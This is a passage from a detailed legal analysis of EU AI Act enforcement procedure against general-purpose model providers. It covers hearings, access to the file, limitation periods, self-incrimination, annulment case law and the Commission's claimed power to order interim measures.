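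The Charter can also require more time for comments. In *Sopropé* (2008), which concerned a Portuguese importer facing a customs bill, the Court of Justice accepted that a period of 8 to 15 days for comments was generally lawful. It left the national court to check whether that importer had been given enough time, and it required the authority to consider the comments with due attention. Ten working days fall within that range, but a developer disputing the design of a biological-weapons test has a harder task than an importer contesting a customs bill. Article 13 of the Procedural Regulation also requires the Commission to take the right to be heard into account when it sets a time limit under the AI Act. The Commission may extend the limit if the company makes a reasoned request before it expires.

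The Commission's duty to give reasons makes it harder to ignore a company's comments. It does not have to answer every argument. But if the company shows that the testers used an older version of the model without its current filter, a decision that did not address this would be vulnerable to challenge, because neither the company nor a judge could tell whether the concern applied to the product on sale.

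### Who else can claim a hearing?

The right to be heard in Article 41 covers individual measures, and a recent dispute over cigarette lighters shows why the word "individual" matters. In 2020 the Commission imposed an extra 20% duty on lighters from the United States, and in 2023 the General Court annulled it because the Commission had not heard Zippo, the manufacturer. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C‑811/23 P / Opinion* records that the General Court thought a measure could adversely affect a company even without an individual procedure against it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-811/23 P* (2025) summarises the opposite view, that the right does not apply to procedures leading to measures of general application. In January 2026 the Court of Justice found no breach of Zippo's right (Del Vecchio, 2026, *Zippo's right to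 a hearing wasn't breached, top EU court rules*).

A request that Anthropic add a filter to one model is plainly individual, so the dispute does not weaken Anthropic's position. If the Commission instead published guidelines telling all developers what kind of filter it expects, no developer could insist on a hearing under Article 41, even if it knew the guidelines were about its model.

A start-up that has built its product on a model the Commission wants withdrawn is an intermediate case, because the measure is individual but addressed to someone else. Article 94 gives rights only to providers of the model. The start-up could cite *Lisrestal*, where the Commission had not dealt with the companies that lost money. But the subsidy decision in that case concerned a known group of recipients. Thousands of businesses may use a popular model, and a court would probably hesitate to make the Commission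 hear them all.

### Why structured dialogue does not replace a hearing

Structured dialogue is optional, so it cannot by itself satisfy the company's right to be heard, which applies in all but urgent cases. It also has a different purpose, since the AI Office can use it to gather information or invite commitments before deciding what it thinks is wrong.

A company may harm its position by treating the structured dialogue as its defence. The Procedural Regulation lists an invitation to such a dialogue, along with information requests and requests for access, among the steps that restart the Commission's five-year period for imposing a fine. The Commission therefore treats the dialogue as part of its investigation, and it could later use what the company's engineers concede in a friendly meeting as evidence.

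The dialogue would still count as a hearing, despite its name, if the AI Office used it to send the company its evidence and the exact measure it had in mind, and then waited ten working days for comments. The Commission could cite *Mukarubega* (2014), where the Court of Justice held that French authorities did not have to hear a woman again before ordering her to leave the country, because they had already heard her properly on her right to stay.

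That precedent is of limited use here because the order to leave followed closely from the finding that she had no right to stay. After finding that a model is dangerous, the Commission must still choose between a filter, limits on who can use the model, and withdrawal. A company that has discussed only a filter has not been heard on withdrawal, even if it discussed the filter in many of the informal compliance dialogues that the AI Office has held since 2025.

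### A model and a chatbot from the same company

In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus added Articles 75a to 75d to the AI Act. They apply when the AI Office supervises AI systems rather than models, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT would be an example, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its underlying model. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the AI Office must follow a much fuller procedure before it formally finds that such a system breaks the rules.

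| Safeguard in the legislation | Model: Article 93 measure | Chatbot: non-compliance decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing of at least 10 working days | Yes, Article 18 through Article 94 | Yes, Article 18 through Article 75d |
| Notice that an investigation has begun | No | Yes |
| Written preliminary findings | No | Yes |
| Advance explanation of the measures considered | No | Yes |
| Access to the file | No, only under the Charter | Yes, on negotiated terms |
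| Reasoned decision if commitments are rejected | No | Yes |

A company can have stronger procedural rights against a minor order than against a severe one, which seems backwards. If OpenAI failed to tell users that they were talking to an AI, the AI Office would have to send it preliminary findings and let it see the file before adopting a non-compliance decision ordering it to add a notice. But if the Commission wanted to remove the underlying model from the EU market, the Act would guarantee only the Article 18 rights to a hearing, a statement of grounds and information about remedies.

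The contrast is slightly weaker than the table suggests. Preliminary findings are compulsory before a non-compliance decision, but the AI Office also has the ordinary powers of a product authority over these systems, including the power to require corrective action. Article 75c sets separate penalties for ignoring corrective action and for ignoring a non-compliance decision, which implies that the AI Office can order corrective action without adopting such a decision. A company that received an order like this for its chatbot would have the protection of Article 18 and a general guarantee of its rights of defence, leaving it only slightly better off than a model provider.

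The difference is also partly justified, because it makes sense to give a company more procedure where the authority has stronger tools. The AI Office can impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company change its chatbot, while Article 101 provides for ordinary fines on model providers and no daily payments. The justification is only partial because the Commission can order the withdrawal of a model, which is the strongest tool of all.

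The Charter probably closes the gap on the essentials. The Commission has to disclose the evidence it relies on, and I expect it must also disclose the measure it has in mind, because a company cannot argue that a milder measure would work without knowing what the Commission is considering.

Under the case law that Mendes and Eckes quote, legislation cannot restrict the right to be heard, so silence in Article 94 can hardly restrict it. This would hold even if lawmakers wanted a lighter procedure for models, as the Commission could argue, perhaps rightly, from the fact that they rewrote the procedure for chatbots in 2026 and left Article 94 unchanged.

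The Charter settles fewer of the practical details. Article 75c requires a document called preliminary findings, so a company that has not received one can object the same day. A model provider relying on the Charter would have to argue about whether a ten-page letter contained enough evidence, perhaps for the first time before a judge and after the model had left the market. The Charter also sets no timetable for access to the file and no rules on who may read confidential documents.

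The Commission is now writing those details for AI systems. On 12 October 2026 it published a draft regulation on proceedings under Articles 75c and 75d, with feedback open until 9 November and adoption planned for the last quarter of the year. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that companies would get access to the file only through outside advisers. Any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, with a limit of ten years. The draft defines its scope by reference to Article 75(1), so it would not help a provider facing an Article 93 measure.

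Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš broadly supported the rules on file access and limitation periods in the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). They also asked for stronger protection for third parties that give the Commission information, and for equal procedural treatment on time limits. Protecting informants matters because the best evidence about a developer may come from a former employee or a small testing company that depends on access to the developer's models. But it conflicts with the developer's interest in knowing who told the Commission what.

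### A timeline for a non-urgent mitigation request

The Procedural Regulation, in force since 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), contains counting rules that also apply to time limits under the AI Act itself. A period starts on the working day after the event that triggers it. Here is how an invented case might run in early 2027, after an evaluation has found that a model gives novices serious help with biological weapons:

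- Monday 18 January: the AI Office opens a structured dialogue. It ends on 29 January without commitments that the Commission is willing to accept.
- Monday 1 February: the Commission sends the provider its evidence, the filter it intends to request and its provisional reasons.
- Tuesday 2 February: the ten working days begin.
- Wednesday 10 February: the provider asks for more time to repeat the tests. The Commission extends the deadline to 1 March.
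- Monday 15 February: the original period would have ended at midnight.
- Friday 26 February: the provider submits its comments, and the Commission acknowledges them the same day.
- Monday 22 March: the Commission adopts the request and sends it to the provider, with exact grounds, an answer to the main objections, and notice of the two-month limit for an annulment action. It sets 30 April as the date for installing the filter.

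Without the dialogue and the extension, the Commission could have adopted the request as early as 16 February, 15 days after it sent its evidence. It would still have needed to read the provider's comments first. If it had issued a decision the morning after receiving a long technical reply, the provider could have complained that the Commission had not read it.

Waiting until the last day to submit a document is risky because, under the Procedural Regulation, the Commission is deemed to have received a digital document on the day it sends an acknowledgement, which may be later than the day the company uploaded it. In this example, the provider must also install the filter three weeks before the deadline for going to court, so it cannot leave the model unchanged while it takes the full two months to decide whether to sue.

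In a fining case, the provider would have had at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, so until 22 February if they had arrived on 1 February. That is only a week longer than the minimum for the filter. The shorter deadline under Article 94 is a less serious disadvantage than the possibility of having to reply without access to the file.

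## What further rights apply before a fine, and how does the company see the evidence?

Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send written preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and give access to its file. The AI Act gives none of these rights to a provider that the Commission asks to withdraw a model. Article 101 requires the Commission to adopt "procedural safeguards" for fines, but Article 93, which covers withdrawal requests, has no similar requirement. The Commission therefore probably had no power to extend its Procedural Regulation to Article 93 measures.

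The safeguards for fines are still weaker than those in EU competition cases, where the Commission also investigates, decides and sets the fine. A provider has no right to an oral hearing, and its engineers may never see evidence that its outside lawyers can read.

### From opening to decision

The European Commission's Procedural Regulation allows the Commission to open proceedings that could lead to a fine, but sets no minimum level of suspicion and does not require it to tell the company. Opening proceedings changes little for the company, because the Commission can send questions, evaluate the model and request Article 93 measures before then. It does restart the period in which the Commission can impose a fine, and it ends the Commission's power to order interim measures under Article 5(3).

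The AI Act does not specify what preliminary findings must contain. In *Musique Diffusion française* (1983), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission must warn a company that it is considering a fine and set out the main facts and legal points that could justify one. These include how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and whether it was intentional or negligent. The Commission did not have to announce the amount. By analogy, a provider accused of breaching Article 55 should learn which risk it failed to mitigate, what evidence the Commission has and why it considers the provider at least negligent.

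The 21 days for a reply include weekends, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The March 2026 draft allowed only 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). That matched the minimum in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition-style law for the largest online platforms. CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases, in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The Commission settled on three weeks, which is short for a company that has to repeat tests. A Chinese developer would also have to translate any internal records it wanted to use. Companies can ask for an extension, but the Commission does not have to grant one.

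The reply can be at most 50 pages long, with up to 4,700 characters on each page, which allows nearly 40,000 words of English. The Commission's findings have no page limit. Annexes do not count towards the company's limit if they only supply evidence and are proportionate in number and length. A company could attach a long report on its repeated tests, but it could not move its legal arguments into an annex. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to waive the limit in complex cases, but the final text includes no waiver.

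Everything in the reply must be correct, complete and not misleading. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A court could read those words as covering the reply as well as answers to formal questions. A company that exaggerates its safeguards in its defence may therefore risk a fine for that too.

The Commission then adopts a fining decision or, if it finds no grounds for one, closes the proceedings by decision. It has no fixed deadline, but Article 41 of the Charter requires it to act within a reasonable time. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, the Commission must let that company comment before closing the case.

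The draft allowed the Commission to reopen closed proceedings "at any time". CCIA Europe wanted to limit this to cases with significant new evidence. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) objected that a change in systemic risk could justify reopening even if the provider had done nothing new, for example if someone else released a tool that made an old model much more dangerous. The final text drops "at any time" but keeps the change in risk as a ground, along with broken commitments and misleading information. Since that list is not exhaustive, dropping the phrase probably makes little practical difference.

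### How long the Commission has to impose a fine

The Commission can fine a provider only within five years of the conduct. If the conduct continues, the five years start when it stops. A company that leaves a model on the market without mitigating a known risk is probably still in breach, so the five years would not have begun.

Investigative steps restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, but it normally ends after ten years at the latest. If a provider ends a breach on 1 March 2027, the Commission has until early March 2032 to fine it. An information request in September 2031 would extend the period to September 2036. A further request in 2035 would extend it only to March 2037, the ten-year limit. Time during which a Commission decision is before the EU courts does not count.

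CCIA Europe asked the Commission to give an exhaustive list of the steps that restart the period, and to have those steps pause it instead. The Commission did neither. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) supports the restarts because complex investigations take time, and describes five years as consistent with competition law.

That is true of the main period, but competition law is more favourable to companies on two details. It gives the Commission only three years to fine a company for failing to answer questions properly, and it restarts the period only when the Commission or a national authority has notified at least one of the companies involved. The Procedural Regulation sets a five-year period for every infringement and does not mention notification. An internal step that the company knew nothing about could therefore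 arguably restart the period, though a court might well reject that reading, since the purpose of a time limit is to let a company know when it can no longer be fined.

The article on time limits also mentions periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until a company complies. Uuk pointed out that neither the AI Act nor the draft set out grounds, a procedure or a maximum for such payments against model providers, and asked the Commission to specify them. The final text still mentions the payments without explaining them, so the Commission would struggle to impose one.

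### Who can read the file?

A provider must ask for access to the file, and the Commission grants it only after sending the preliminary findings. The provider then receives all the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. It has to hire outsiders to see the rest.

A limited number of external lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read all accessible documents in full. These advisers cannot be employees of the company, and the company must give the Commission their names in advance. They must follow terms of disclosure that the Commission sets by decision. The terms forbid them to discuss the documents with anyone who has not signed the terms. If an adviser takes a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, the adviser and the company must inform the Commission. The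 Commission can provide the documents electronically or require the advisers to read them on its premises.

Even for outside advisers, the right of access does not cover correspondence and internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel or national authorities. In exceptional cases, the Commission can also withhold or redact a document if disclosure would harm the party that supplied it more than it would help the defence. To avoid disproportionate delay or administrative burden, it may provide redacted documents instead of setting up full access.

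Here is how this might work if the Commission accused a developer of ignoring the risk that its model could help people make biological weapons:

| Document | Company's engineers | Named outside advisers |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own test results | Already have them | Yes |
| A rival's safety report that the findings cite | Redacted version | Normally in full |
| A customer's complaint that the findings do not cite | Only if the Commission releases a redacted version | Normally in full |
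| The scientific panel's internal discussion | No | No |
| The Commission's raw test logs | Unclear | Unclear |

The test logs in the last row could decide the case. A log of a model's answers is evidence, unlike an official's memo about what to do next, though the Commission might call both internal documents. In competition cases, the Commission's 2005 notice on access to the file entitles companies to see the results and methodology of studies the Commission has commissioned. A court would probably expect similar disclosure here, at least when the Commission relies on the tests to prove its case.

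The logs matter more because the company may have had to switch off its own logging during the evaluation. The Actuarial Association of Europe warned that this could make it harder for the Commission to justify later measures, because it might be unable to show what its evaluators had done. The Commission would therefore be wise to keep thorough records whenever it asks a company to stop logging.

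The exclusion of scientific-panel documents also gives the Commission an advantage. The Commission may disclose and use otherwise excluded information when this is necessary to prove an infringement, but the company has no matching right to obtain information that would help it. If one expert on the panel thought a test was badly designed but was outvoted, the company would have no right under the Procedural Regulation to find out. Competition law also protects internal opinions, but few competition cases depend so heavily on the views of an expert panel.

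### Protecting secrets and complainants

Providers have interests on both sides of the confidentiality rules. A provider fighting a fine wants to read its rivals' documents, but its own documents may later be used in a rival's case. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, asked for both stronger rights of defence and narrower access to the file in the same response. Both requests make sense for its members, but the Commission could not fully grant one without weakening the other.

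The Commission can require a company to mark its business secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission disagrees with a claim or considers disclosure more important than confidentiality, the company has one week to object. The Commission can then adopt a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week after notifying the company of that decision before disclosing the information. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to extend the first week when there are many documents. The final text does not mention this, although the general rule on extending deadlines might allow it.

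Read literally, these rules protect only information that the Commission obtains for proceedings it has already opened. They would not cover the answers to the August 2026 information requests, because the Commission had not announced any proceedings. The companies that answered can instead rely on Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects confidential information more generally.

Uuk was more worried about complainants. A start-up that depends on a model could lose access to it or face higher prices if the provider learned of the complaint. Uuk proposed that the Commission keep a complainant's identity confidential by default. The final regulation does not include this rule, but protects "other confidential information" as well as business secrets, which could cover the start-up's name. In competition cases, the Commission already accepts a risk of retaliation as a reason for anonymity.

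### Would a hearing help?

In a competition case, the company can request an oral hearing in its written reply. A hearing officer independent of the investigators runs the hearing and may let the parties ask questions. The officer also decides disputes about file access, confidentiality and extra time. BSA, a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked for an oral hearing and an independent officer under the AI Act (BSA, 2026), but the final regulation provides for neither.

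| | AI Act draft, March 2026 | AI Act final rules | Competition cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to reply | 14 days | 21 days | 4 weeks |
| Page limit for the reply | 50 | 50 | None in the procedural regulation |
| Oral hearing on request | No | No | Yes |
| Hearing officer | No | No | Yes |

A company that challenged a fine only because it had no oral hearing would probably lose, since written comments are generally enough under EU law. But BSA argued that writing may not be enough to settle disputes about a model's design, training and risks. If engineers and evaluators scored the same answer differently, for example, they could probably work out why faster in a meeting than by exchanging documents. The AI Office is free to invite them to one, but the company cannot demand it.

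The lack of a hearing officer may matter more. If a company thinks the Commission is withholding a useful test result, it has to complain to the Commission, probably to the same AI Office staff who are building the case against it. It may have only three weeks to reply to the findings, so a quick and independent answer would be valuable. Otherwise, it may have to reply without the test result and raise the issue later in court.

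It makes sense to keep engineers away from restricted documents, because a rival's safety report might describe how its model works or how to get around its safeguards, and a competitor's engineer who read it could not forget it. Outside advisers normally get fuller access under the AI Act than they would in a competition case, but the company itself gets less. In competition cases, the company normally receives non-confidential versions of the accessible file, while under the AI Act it is guaranteed only the documents that the findings cite.

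This arrangement works better in cartel cases than in cases about AI models. A lawyer can read an email about fixing prices and understand most of it. An outside expert reading a rival's report on a failed safety filter may need to know how the client's filter differs, but cannot show the report to the engineer who built the client's filter. The company must also find an expert who understands frontier models and does not work for the company. Uuk described the pool of qualified evaluators as very limited, and the Commission is recruiting from it too.

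The advisers have one week after getting access to request a redacted version for the company or access for more outsiders. The Commission may grant either request only exceptionally, when it is indispensable to the right to be heard. Because a request for wider access can cover only external advisers, a later paragraph's reference to extending access to "specified individuals or undertakings" probably does not include the company's own engineers. The company would do better to ask for a summary that explains the technical point without revealing the rival's secrets. If the Commission refused, and the fine depended on a passage that only an insider could have rebutted, the company would have a serious complaint under the Charter.

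The consultation had more effect on the rules for outside evaluators. CCIA Europe had complained that providers could not object to an expert, and the final text lets providers submit reasoned observations. Uuk had asked for declarations of interest and a way to remove experts who lost their independence, and the Commission added both. It did not adopt Uuk's proposals to publish summaries of evaluations or to give researchers and civil society groups a formal way to submit evidence.

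A provider that receives only an Article 93 request has none of these rights to the file. It could get them by refusing to comply, if the Commission then opened fining proceedings over the refusal. The preliminary findings would have to identify the request it had refused, and the file would probably contain the evidence behind that request. A provider asked to withdraw its model might therefore not see the case for withdrawal in detail until it had risked a fine by keeping the model on sale.

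### Which questions can a company refuse to answer?

The Procedural Regulation does not mention self-incrimination, but the EU courts recognise a limited right to refuse to incriminate oneself. In *Orkem* (1989), the Commission had questioned a French chemical company about a suspected plastics cartel. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could require the company to hand over documents and state facts, even if these helped to prove an infringement. But the Commission could not make the company give answers that amounted to admitting the infringement, because the Commission had to prove it. The Commission could ask who had attended meetings and when, but it could not ask some of its questions about the purpose of the companies' actions.

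An AI developer would have to say when its managers received the results of a biological-weapons test and hand over the memo approving the model's release. It could refuse to answer "Why did you decide not to mitigate this risk?" because the question assumes the breach. The August 2026 questions about model theft and monitoring after release appear to have been factual, so the right to refuse would have given companies little basis for withholding answers.

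This right is not easy to reconcile with Article 55, which requires a provider that does not adhere to the Code to show how else it complies. The provider can refuse to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, but it cannot rely on *Orkem* to avoid describing them.

Individuals have a stronger right to silence than companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), Italy's financial markets regulator had fined a man €50,000 for refusing to answer questions about suspected insider dealing. The Court of Justice held that a person can stay silent, even about facts, if the answers could help establish their liability for an offence that carries criminal or similarly severe penalties. The Court distinguished this rule from its case law on companies. An engineer at OpenAI could not normally use the judgment to excuse the company's silence, since the Commission addresses its questions to the provider and can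 fine only the provider. The engineer's position would be different if they could be prosecuted personally under national law over the same facts.

Companies should also be careful about what their lawyers write down. Under *AM&S* (1982) and *Akzo Nobel* (2010), EU competition law protects legal advice only if it comes from independent lawyers qualified in Europe and relates to the company's rights of defence. If the courts applied the same rule to the AI Act, a memo from an in-house lawyer in San Francisco warning that a release might breach Article 55 would be unprotected and would be strong evidence of intent or negligence.

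### What happens if the Commission breaks these rules?

A procedural mistake does not automatically cancel a decision. The company normally has to show that it could have defended itself better without the mistake. It does not have to prove that it would have won, a point UPS established by challenging the Commission's January 2013 decision to block its takeover of TNT, another parcel company.

The Commission had predicted harm in 15 member states using an econometric model, which estimated statistically how the merger would affect prices. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-265/17 P Commission v United Parcel Service* (2019), the final model differed considerably from the one UPS had seen, and the Commission had not let UPS comment on the changes. The General Court annulled the decision in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment. UPS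 had lost a chance to defend itself better, and losing even a slight chance was enough for the decision to be annulled.

The Commission argued that merger cases have to move quickly, but the argument failed. The Commission had changed the model more than two months before the decision and could not explain why it had been unable to give UPS a short deadline for comments, according to MLex's *UPS-TNT verdict exhorts EC to engage with economists*. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court, also thought that if the Commission chose to run complex analyses, it had to do so early enough to fit the timetable, National Law Review reports.

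An evaluation of an AI model could easily produce the same problem. Suppose the preliminary findings state that a model gave dangerous help in 30% of tests, based on scores from an automated grader. The company shows that the grader was unreliable. The Commission asks biologists to rescore the answers, gets a figure of 22% and imposes the fine anyway. The new figure is better for the company, but the company should still be able to check the biologists' method, because it could be wrong too. If the Commission kept their method secret, the company would have a strong case for annulment under *UPS*.

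In June 2022 the General Court annulled the whole of a decision that had imposed an even larger fine on Qualcomm, a chip maker. The Commission had fined Qualcomm €997 million in 2018, according to *EU General Court quashes Qualcomm antitrust fine for “exclusivity payments”* (Killick, Komninos and colleagues, 2022). The Commission objected to Qualcomm's payments to Apple, which were conditional on Apple buying all its LTE chipsets, used for 4G connections, from Qualcomm.

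One procedural problem, according to National Law Review, was that the Commission failed to produce proper notes of seven meetings or calls with other companies while Qualcomm was consulting the file. For four of them, it produced only very brief notes after the decision. Chilling Competition (2022) explains that the General Court held that the Commission could not avoid giving access to the file by collecting incriminating evidence orally. The AI Office will probably talk to former employees, customers and independent testers, and a provider could use this part of the judgment to demand notes of those conversations.

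The other problem arose because the Commission had narrowed its case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Abuse of dominance on the LTE chipsets market* (2022) explains that the original accusation covered two kinds of chipset and the final decision covered only one. Qualcomm had built its economic defence around both, so the Commission should have let it adapt its analysis. Dropping an accusation usually helps a company, but here it made part of Qualcomm's evidence less relevant. The same could happen if a developer answered accusations about biological and cyber risks with one combined study, and the Commission then fined it only over the cyber risk.

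*Qualcomm* does not show that one missing note is enough to cancel a fine, because the General Court also found serious errors in the Commission's economic analysis. For example, the Commission had not considered that Apple had no technical alternative for most of the chips it needed. White & Case notes that the judgment leaves open whether each procedural breach would have been enough alone.

In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a cement cartel case, the Court of Justice set a higher bar for some disclosure breaches. If the Commission relied on a document that the company never saw, the court disregards the document and asks whether the decision would have been different without it. If the Commission withheld a document that could have helped the company, the company only has to show that it could have used the document in its defence. An AI developer with a good argument that the Commission withheld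 favourable test results is therefore in a better position than one that wasn't shown one of many pieces of evidence against it.

A company that wins on procedure may also escape a fine only temporarily. In a case about a PVC cartel, the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision in June 1994 because the Commission had not authenticated it properly. The Commission adopted a new decision the following month, and the Court largely upheld it in 2002. The Procedural Regulation makes it easier for the Commission to adopt a new decision by suspending the five-year limitation period while a case is in court.

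UPS, by contrast, won too late for the judgment to be useful. FedEx bought TNT in 2016 (Jones Day, 2019), the year before UPS won in the General Court. UPS then sought about €1.7 billion in damages, but the General Court dismissed the claim in 2022 because UPS had not shown that the Commission's mistakes caused its losses. A provider that has to withdraw a model is more like UPS than Qualcomm. It could cite *UPS* to challenge the order, since that judgment relied partly on the Charter and did not concern a fine. But if it took four years to win, as UPS did, it would probably have replaced the model long before then.

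## Can the Commission block a model before hearing the company?

Article 5(3) of the Procedural Regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the EU market, before it opens proceedings and, in a real emergency, before it hears the provider. But the Commission wrote this power into its own regulation, and the AI Act does not mention it. A blocked provider would have a good argument that only the EU's legislators, the European Parliament and the Council, could create such a power. Even if the provider won, the Commission could probably get a similar result with an urgent request under Article 93 of the AI Act.

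### What the Commission must show

Under Article 5(3), the European Commission must make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the AI Act. It must also show urgency due to a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.

The best guide to the first condition is a competition case, *La Cinq SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1992). La Cinq, a French television channel, asked the Commission to order the European Broadcasting Union to give it adequate access to sports coverage while the Commission investigated. The Commission refused, partly because it saw no "clear and flagrant" breach. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, held that a prima facie finding does not need the certainty of a final decision. By analogy, if company records showed that managers had released a model after it gave novices serious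 help with a pathogen in tests, the Commission could block the model without first settling every dispute about those tests.

Some dangerous models would still fall outside Article 5(3). If the provider had met all its duties, there would be no infringement to find, and the Commission would have to use Article 93(1)(b) instead. The Commission would also struggle to use Article 5(3) against older models whose providers have until August 2027 to comply.

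The damage must be serious but need not be irreparable. That is a lower bar than in *La Cinq*, where the court required either serious and irreparable damage to the company requesting interim measures or intolerable damage to the public interest. Urgency also depends partly on the Commission's own conduct. If the AI Office had known about a problem for three months, a judge would want to know what had changed to make it urgent.

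Keeping a model off the market is one example of what the Commission may order. It could instead require a provider to switch off an agent's internet access in the EU. It might also try to stop a launch, although the provider would reply that it cannot infringe duties about marketed models before it has marketed one. The Commission could answer with its view that Article 55 covers development, but that argument is untested.

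Oddly, the Commission loses the power once it opens fining proceedings, even if a worse danger comes to light a month later.

### What Article 5(3) leaves out

Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration for an interim order. It does not require the Commission to renew the order after a fixed period or to open proceedings after issuing it. Read literally, it would allow an interim ban to outlast the commercial life of the model. A court would probably not accept that, because competition case law requires interim measures to be temporary and to go no further than the situation demands. But the provider would have to go to court to get an end date.

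Article 5(3) does not mention a hearing either, but Article 94 of the AI Act gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. An interim decision is plainly a "decision" within Article 18, so the Commission could skip the prior hearing only in cases too urgent for one, and would then owe the company a prompt hearing and review. The Commission could not exclude these rights in its own regulation, because they come from the AI Act. The drafters may have had Article 18 in mind, since the odd phrase "serious damage to health, safety requirements" seems to combine wording from Article 18 and other laws on interim measures.

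The Commission therefore has to pass two tests of urgency, one for issuing the order and one for issuing it before hearing the company. A risk may be urgent enough to justify an order this month and still leave time to give the company ten working days to comment. If the Commission spent three weeks drafting the order, it would have trouble explaining why it could not have sent the company its evidence during that time.

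When ten days is too long to wait, a short hearing is still more consistent with the Charter than none. In April 2024, the Commission gave TikTok two days to respond to its plan to suspend a rewards programme in TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos. TikTok suspended the programme itself before the Commission adopted an order.

The later review matters most to a company that can fix the problem quickly. Suppose the Commission blocks a model on Monday because it lacks a filter for questions about pathogens, and the company installs one on Thursday. The review would require the Commission to consider whether the ban was still justified. But the Commission may leave the ban in place, so the review does not replace a time limit.

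The company would also have no access to the file, because there would be no preliminary findings at this stage. It would have to rely on the Charter to see the evidence behind the order, probably while losing sales.

Article 101 of the AI Act does not include disobeying an interim decision in the conduct that the Commission can fine. The decision would still be legally binding, but to punish a company for ignoring it, the Commission would have to fine the underlying infringement, or make an Article 93 request and fine the company for refusing it.

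### Could the Commission give itself this power?

Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act cover the supervision of general-purpose models, and none of their headings, as listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5*, refers to interim measures. The Commission based the Procedural Regulation on Article 92(6), which concerns arrangements for evaluations, including the choice of experts, and Article 101(6), which concerns "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine.

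Article 5(3) fits neither of them well. A ban is not part of an evaluation. It is also hard to describe as an arrangement for fining proceedings, because the Commission can order it only before those proceedings begin, and it is not a safeguard for the provider. The regulation's statement of its scope does not mention interim measures, and no recital explains them.

This is a Treaty issue as well as a drafting one, because the Procedural Regulation is an implementing act. Under Article 290 TFEU, legislators can let the Commission supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law through delegated acts, which the Parliament or the Council can block. Under Article 291, they can let it adopt implementing acts, which only ensure that the law applies uniformly. A committee of member state representatives supervises implementing acts, and the Parliament cannot veto them.

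The Court of Justice explained the limit on implementing acts in *Parliament v Commission* (2014), a case about the European job-centre network EURES. An implementing act may add detail to a law if it respects the law's essential aims and is necessary or appropriate for applying the law. But it may not amend or supplement the law, even on non-essential points.

The Court applied this test generously. The Commission had opened EURES to private agencies and set up a management board, neither of which appeared in the legislation. The Parliament objected to these and four other features and lost on all six. The Commission could therefore argue that the AI Act does not exclude interim measures, just as the EURES legislation did not exclude private agencies. However, the EURES legislation asked for cooperation between employment services and left the Commission to work out how it would operate,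 whereas the AI Act lists the Commission's powers over model providers one by one.

*Parliament v Council* (2012), an earlier case about enforcement powers, is more useful to a provider. The Court of Justice annulled Council rules for sea patrols that let border guards stop, search and seize ships and take the people on board to another country. It held that giving guards such powers involved political choices that were for the legislators to make, and could interfere with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislators had to be involved. The Court annulled the rules even though the EU's border code allowed the Council to supplement the code's non-essential elements, which is more than an implementing act can do today.

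A provider would argue that if the Council could not create enforcement powers under a broader mandate, the Commission cannot do so under a narrower one. The Commission would reply that seizing people at sea is far more serious than delaying a software product, and that the legislators had already decided that the Commission could take models off the market. Both arguments have some force, but neither shows where the AI Act authorises an interim decision.

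### How other EU laws do it

When EU legislators want to give the Commission interim powers over companies, they usually write those powers into the law itself. The table compares Article 5(3) with competition law, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

| | Where the power appears | Damage required | Duration | Proceedings already open? | Fine for disobeying? |
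|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Article 8, Regulation 1/2003 | Serious and irreparable | Fixed period, renewable | Not stated | Yes |
| Digital Services Act | Article 70 | Serious | Fixed period, renewable | Yes | Yes |
| Digital Markets Act | Article 24 | Serious and irreparable | Fixed period, renewable | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, models | Only in the Procedural Regulation | Serious | Not stated | No | Not listed |

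Article 79 of the AI Act similarly requires national authorities to take provisional measures against a risky AI system if its operator does not correct it in time. The legislators therefore had temporary bans in mind when they wrote the Act, but provided for them only against systems, not models.

The legislators also had a later opportunity to address this. The draft Procedural Regulation, published in March 2026, already contained Article 5(3), and PPC Land (2026) pointed out that a ban before any formal finding could disrupt businesses that had built advertising campaigns on the blocked model. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act on 8 July, twelve days before the Commission adopted the final Procedural Regulation, but left Article 93 unchanged. The Commission could argue that the legislators saw its draft and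 did not object. A provider could reply that they did not endorse it either, and a court would probably give little weight to either point.

### The Commission's best replies

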